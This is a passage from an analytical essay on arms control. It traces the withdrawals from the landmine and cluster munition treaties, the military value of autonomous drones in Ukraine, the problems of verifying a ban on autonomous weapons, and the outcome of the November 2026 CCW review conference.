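The United States joined neither treaty, but for three decades it came close to observing the mine ban. It stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and made no new ones. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States used them only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country to clear them. Successive presidents disagreed about whether to join eventually, and the usual objection was that American forces needed mines in Korea. Petrova thinks the mine and cluster treaties restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy. The mine treaty cannot explain all of this restraint, because the export moratorium came five years before it.

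The war in Ukraine changed American policy on both weapons. Human Rights Watch (2025) counts at least seven American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced that it would also send antipersonnel mines, as a "limited exception" to its own rules. Ukraine broke the Ottawa Treaty by accepting them.

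The Trump administration went further on 2 December 2025, when Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 Biden policy and removed the geographic limits on American use of mines. His memo lets senior commanders decide where and when to lay "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a set time but are still banned by the mine ban treaty. That month the United States also voted for the first time against the UN General Assembly's annual resolution supporting the cluster munition treaty. Russia cast the only other vote against it.

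In September 2025, Israel signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026, the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye, through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies. Bulgaria belongs to the treaty banning cluster munitions, which forbids members to transfer the weapons or help others do so.

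Two American administrations with very different views of international law disregarded the stigma against these weapons once an ally needed them. The stigma had been easier to respect while American forces had little use for mines.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. It left the Ottawa Treaty in December, together with Estonia and Latvia. Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Poland's withdrawal took effect last, on 20 February, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Abramson calls the five Ottawa withdrawals the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

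All five governments cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the treaty and has mined Ukraine extensively. Mines let a small army slow an attacker along a long border without posting soldiers everywhere. The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reported that, according to military analysts, leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to start producing mines. Finland finished destroying its stockpile of a million mines in 2015, and Poland had destroyed a similar number by 2016.

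Campaigners replied that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and would endanger the countries' own people for decades. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) notes that Finns and Poles still ask local authorities to clear explosives left from the Second World War. An appeal against the withdrawals had the support of 101 Nobel laureates, including Poland's former president Lech Wałęsa. At the members' meeting in December 2025, some delegations denied that mines had enough military value to justify the harm, while others acknowledged the departing states' fears. The final report expressed "regret", which New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama considered too weak. The campaigners have strong evidence of the harm mines do, but it does not show whether mines would help stop a Russian army, which is what the governments were asking.

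Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma around mines and make it easier for warring factions elsewhere to use them again. Norway's choice shows that bordering Russia does not by itself force a state to leave. Most of the other remaining members face no comparable threat, so their continued membership is weaker evidence that the ban would survive one.

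Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. Under Article 20 of the Ottawa Treaty, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree in June 2025 proposing withdrawal. In July, Ukraine informed the other members that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the treaty does not provide for. The members rejected the suspension in December and called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty.

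The drafters evidently wanted to hold states to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it. But the clause also gives a worried government a reason to leave while still at peace, as the five did. Ukraine's use of mines suggests the clause does little to restrain an army fighting for its country's survival.

Finland and Poland joined the Ottawa Treaty only in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed remote. They gave up a weapon they did not expect to need, and changed their minds when they thought they might. Fear of reprisal, which helped keep gas off the battlefield, does little to deter mine use, because a defender lays mines mostly on its own land and Russia was already using them without restraint. A ban agreed in peacetime can still do a great deal of good, since it empties arsenals and gives armies years to plan without the weapon. But members' compliance in those years is weak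 evidence of what they will do under threat.

### What autonomy is worth in battle

Autonomy is most useful where a human operator would be too slow or out of contact. Warships have automatic guns because operators would be too slow, while small drones in Ukraine increasingly lose contact with their pilots. Pilots steer most of these drones by radio, which both armies jam. The link often fails near the end of an attack, when the drone flies low near the target, so developers have added software that keeps the drone on course once the pilot has marked a target.

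Autonomy can make weapons much more effective. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of Ukrainian drone attacks from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. That reduces the number of drones needed for each successful attack from between five and ten to fewer than two. Even if the true gain is half as large, an army under attack would be reluctant to give it up.

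Most of this benefit does not require a machine to choose whom to attack, however, because the pilot has already chosen. Armies can also defeat jamming without autonomy by steering a drone through a long fibre-optic cable, as both sides in Ukraine do, although the cable adds weight and can snag. These methods could make a ban easier to accept, as dazzlers did for blinding lasers, because they give armies much of what they want legally.

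A drone that needs a pilot to find and mark its target takes up that pilot's time, and it is useless if jamming cuts the video before the pilot finds a target. A drone that searches for its own targets could work beyond the range of any control link, and one person could launch dozens. An army short of soldiers has good reason to want such a weapon.

### A ban on weapons that target people

Scharre set out four options in *Army of None*. States could ban all fully autonomous weapons, or only those that target people. They could instead agree on non-binding "rules of the road" to stop autonomous systems from starting or escalating a crisis, or adopt a general principle that humans must exercise judgement in war. He doubted that a complete ban would succeed, since a state that suspected its rivals of cheating would want autonomous weapons of its own.

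He thought a ban on weapons that target people more promising because armies would give up less. People on foot, unlike incoming missiles, move slowly enough for an operator to decide when to fire, and armies already have many other ways to fight them. Weapons that target people are also more horrifying because their targets have no way to escape comparable to a crew climbing out of a tank to get away from an anti-tank weapon.

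The war in Ukraine has weakened the first part of this reasoning. Armies now use small drones to attack individual soldiers in trenches, on foot and on motorcycles, and killing infantry is one of the drones' main uses. Soldiers still move slowly, but jamming can cut off a drone's operator whatever the target's speed. An army with more drones than pilots also gains by letting the drones choose which people to attack.

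Five governments' withdrawals from the mine ban treaty support the same conclusion. They left because they wanted a weapon that attacks people without an operator and holds ground where there are no soldiers to spare. An autonomous drone or gun could do the same, and its makers could design it to switch off after the war, so those governments might well prefer it to a mine. They would be reluctant to sign a ban on it.

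Scharre's option would still restrict armies less than a complete ban, because they could keep their missile defences and tank-hunting munitions. How much it would weaken them now depends mainly on what a drone may do after it loses its link to the pilot. If the rule allowed the drone to finish an attack on a soldier the pilot had already chosen, armies would keep most of the improvement Bondar describes. If it required a working link until impact, jamming would defeat many of their drones, and the states closest to Russia would have little reason to join.

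## Verification, holdout states and the choice of forum

A government that agreed to keep pilots in charge of its drones would want to know whether its enemies were doing the same. The earlier bans offer little guidance on how to find out. Members of the mine and cluster munition treaties mostly report on their own compliance, and the laser protocol has no verification system.

### How states check the earlier bans

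The Ottawa Treaty gives each member four years from joining to destroy its stockpile and ten to clear its mined land. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows eight years for stockpiles and ten for clearance. Members of both must report every year on what they hold, what they have destroyed, how many weapons they are keeping for training and which areas are still contaminated. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, neither treaty has a formal inspection regime. But a member of the Ottawa Treaty that suspects another of violating it can ask for an explanation, and the members can vote to send a fact-finding mission.

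Campaigners do much of the remaining verification. Researchers for their annual surveys compare governments' reports with field evidence and name the members that miss a deadline. Stockpiles can be counted and the deadlines for destroying them are fixed, so there is little room for argument about whether Greece and Ukraine are late.

Using these weapons in war also leaves evidence. A deminer can dig up a mine and identify the model, and a cluster bomb leaves its casing and duds behind. Showing who used the weapon is often harder, as in the unresolved cases on the Thai-Cambodian border and in Mali.

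Because the laser protocol does not ban production, a state could develop a blinding laser in secret without breaking the rules. Its use would not stay secret for long, because enemy doctors would soon see soldiers with burned retinas. Scharre and Lamberth report that no army has fielded such a weapon, although many could build one.

### What states need to see

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban can work without inspectors. An army that holds back for fear of retaliation needs to know when its enemy has stopped holding back, and it can often see this for itself. Inspectors check compliance with the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons, which states can make in secret. But the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using poison gas have no formal verification. The United States and the Soviet Union checked some of their missile limits by satellite. The 1922 treaty limiting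 battleships did not mention verification, perhaps because its drafters assumed nobody could hide a battleship under construction.

The gas ban shows how reciprocity can replace inspection. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the ban would no longer bind them if another country broke it. They needed no inspectors to act on that threat, because a gas attack is not difficult to notice.

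How much verification a state needs also depends on why it complies. If a government thinks mines do its own people more harm than good, it benefits from clearing them whatever its neighbours do. This may be why such light checks have been enough for the mine treaty. The five governments that left it were reacting to Russia, which had never joined and was laying mines openly, rather than to secret cheating.

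Autonomous weapons are more like missiles in this respect. An army that kept its operators in control could lose to one that did not, so it would have a strong reason to watch its rivals closely.

### Two identical drones

Suppose two armies buy the same model of drone. One installs software that lets the drone attack only a target its pilot has marked, while the other installs software that lets it search an area and choose a target itself. An inspector could weigh and photograph both drones without learning which was which, because the airframe, camera, processor and warhead are the same. Scharre and Lamberth make the same point about bombs, missiles and cars, where an observer may be able to see the sensors but not the algorithm.

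Watching drones fight would do little to show whether a person or software chose their targets. Soldiers under attack might notice that no pilot was sending radio signals, but a pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable. If the soldiers captured a drone intact, engineers might find software for choosing targets, but a pilot might still have chosen the target in that particular attack. A government that had complied could not easily prove it either.

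Scharre and Lamberth consider four ways to address the verification problem. The most direct is to let inspectors examine the software. Governments dislike this because an inspector who can read a weapon's code may also find its weaknesses. Techniques that verify what a program does without revealing its code might one day help.

The more serious difficulty is that a state could update its weapons' software after the inspectors left. It could change thousands of drones quickly this way, whereas cheating on a missile treaty requires building missiles, which takes factories and time. Continuous monitoring could detect the change, and engineers might build the limits into the hardware. Scharre and Lamberth think that inspections, even if states agree to them, will be a weak solution until such methods work reliably.

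States could instead limit visible features such as a weapon's size, range or payload, and ignore its software. If they feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones. Cold War treaties used this method when they banned or limited whole classes of missile, because it was harder to check which missiles carried nuclear warheads. But such a ban would also cover small armed drones with human pilots, which are now among the main weapons of both sides in Ukraine. Neither side is likely to give them up to get rid of autonomous ones. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because anyone can fix a grenade to a civilian drone.

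States could also regulate how autonomous weapons behave. They might agree on how close an uncrewed warship may come to another ship, or on how an armed machine must signal before it fires. Each navy could write its own software, and the others would judge how its ships behave. This could work at sea in peacetime, where ships watch one another constantly. It would not work for behaviour that rivals cannot observe, such as the use of AI in nuclear command. A software update could also change a ship's behaviour overnight. Rules of this kind resemble the old limits on bombing cities, which collapsed in war even though everyone could see the violations.

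The last option is to control the chips. Advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on a few suppliers. In 2020 the United States used this to cut off the Chinese company Huawei, and it could block even chips made in Taiwan because the factories there used American equipment. But the method helps only if the banned weapon needs chips that are hard to get. A drone can recognise a vehicle with a small commercial processor, and more efficient software keeps reducing the computing power required. Scharre and Lamberth also warn that export controls can push countries to build their own industries.

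None of these methods would reliably distinguish the two drones. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be no easier to check, because the same drone could run software that targets tanks or software that targets soldiers. A requirement for human control would at least produce orders and mission records, but these would belong to the army under suspicion, which would rarely show them to an enemy.

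### How many states a ban needs

Even the American and Soviet missile treaties, which bound only two states, came under strain when other countries acquired missiles. Because of North Korea and Iran, the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. Washington and Moscow later complained that their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not bind China, although Russian violations finally ended it.

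In *Army of None*, Scharre objected that the governments calling for a ban on autonomous weapons were mostly not major military powers. Crootof argues more generally that it would be hard to call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not.

Campaigners can reply that the Ottawa Treaty was also made without the United States, Russia and China. Its members still destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the United States came close to observing the ban for decades. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a treaty is worthless, but it is less convincing as a forecast for autonomous weapons. Much of the mine treaty's benefit comes from members destroying their own stockpiles and clearing their own land. Most states have few autonomous weapons to destroy and no land to clear of them. They would benefit mainly if their possible enemies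 also gave the weapons up, and those enemies may be the states that refuse to join.

The spread of cheap components weakens the comparison further. Scharre and Lamberth credit the success of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty to the difficulty of building nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, while forecasters in 1970 expected 25 to 30 within a few decades. Autonomous drones are far easier to build, since civilian companies sell the motors, cameras and processors, and much of the software is freely available. Even if the United States, Russia and China agreed on a ban, smaller states and armed groups could keep building them.

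Mines are also easy to make, and armed groups improvise them in large numbers. The treaty has survived this because its members do not need mines of their own to defend against improvised ones. An army facing swarms of autonomous drones might well want autonomous defences, although a ban limited to weapons that target people would allow such defences.

The number of states an agreement needs therefore depends on the weapon. A few navies could set rules for large uncrewed warships among themselves, while a ban on small hunting drones would need almost every state to join.

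### The review conference of November 2026

All three of those powers are members of the CCW, which is the main argument for negotiating there. By the autumn of 2026 most governments wanted to. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that 66 CCW members were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft.

On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine states abstained (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

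Fewer states supported a treaty than that vote suggests, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the committee on the subject, gave the conference a draft mandate. He proposed that states negotiate for 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028 and finish a draft protocol by the end of those talks. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of talks and a draft within 2027. The United States and Russia had said they preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

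Løvold (2026), who openly wants a treaty, gives the fullest account of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed the Peruvian proposal, but by Thursday evening delegates had proposed alternatives to all its main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". Supporters of a treaty then made repeated concessions, including giving up the word "protocol" on Friday night. At about two in the morning the text still contained the phrase "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

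The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as saying that the 128 member states had agreed to draft the instrument over the next two years. They still had to decide which weapons to ban and which to regulate.

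The Swiss foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots considered the mandate watered down, and Løvold concluded that governments serious about such rules must now pursue them elsewhere.

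Earlier mandates partly support both views. In 2021, states asked their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023, they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The experts have moved from possible measures to elements of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. That is progress, as the Swiss said. But states left the instrument's legal nature open in 2023 and again three years later. They were most divided on this question, and the critics are right that the conference achieved nothing on it.

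The CCW's history does not suggest that two more years will settle the matter. States last adopted a CCW protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions left behind by war. At the 2006 review conference, Austria's delegate complained that five years of intensive work on mines other than antipersonnel mines had failed to produce another, according to the United Nations record. The United States was the lone opponent of the laser protocol but changed its mind in 1995. This time there are at least two opponents, and they would be giving up much more.

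### Whether to leave the CCW

Supporters of a treaty could do what Canada did in 1996 and Norway did in 2006, and invite willing governments to negotiate one in another forum. Enough governments would be likely to join, since 94 states signed the cluster munition treaty in Oslo and 98 now say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons, although making a statement in Geneva is easier than signing a treaty.

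They could also expect to finish sooner. The mine and cluster munition treaties each took less than two years. When the CCW's new mandate runs out in 2028, fifteen years will have passed since its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons.

The rules would probably be stronger as well. Russia could not have struck out "prohibitions and restrictions" if a two-thirds majority had been enough. Rosert and Sauer's alternative, majority voting inside the CCW, would avoid a split, but Russia could presumably block that change too.

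However, the United States, Russia and other states developing the weapons would almost certainly stay away. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. A ban on autonomous weapons made in the same way might attract mainly states that had no plans to build them. Those states could easily comply until they felt threatened, as Finland and Poland did before withdrawing from the landmine ban.

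Verification matters more to the choice of forum than either side usually acknowledges. A treaty among governments that reject autonomous weapons on principle could rely on annual reports and campaigners' surveys, as the mine treaty does. A treaty that bound the United States, Russia and China would depend on each being able to check what the others were doing, and nobody yet knows how to make that possible. Getting the major powers to sign a ban in the CCW would therefore not be enough to make it hold between them.

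A treaty outside the CCW would still have practical effects. If it banned transfers and assistance, as the mine and cluster munition treaties do, companies in member states could not legally supply the banned weapons to anyone. The effect on supply would depend on which states joined. Members could also refuse to take part in operations that used these weapons, which would be awkward for the United States if many of its allies signed.

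Governments can use both forums. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the Ottawa Treaty, but all four accepted the weaker CCW protocol on mines, as amended in 1996. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could likewise agree on strong rules among themselves and keep negotiating weaker ones with everyone else. Persuading enough governments to start is difficult because the new CCW mandate gives hesitant ones a respectable reason to wait until 2028.
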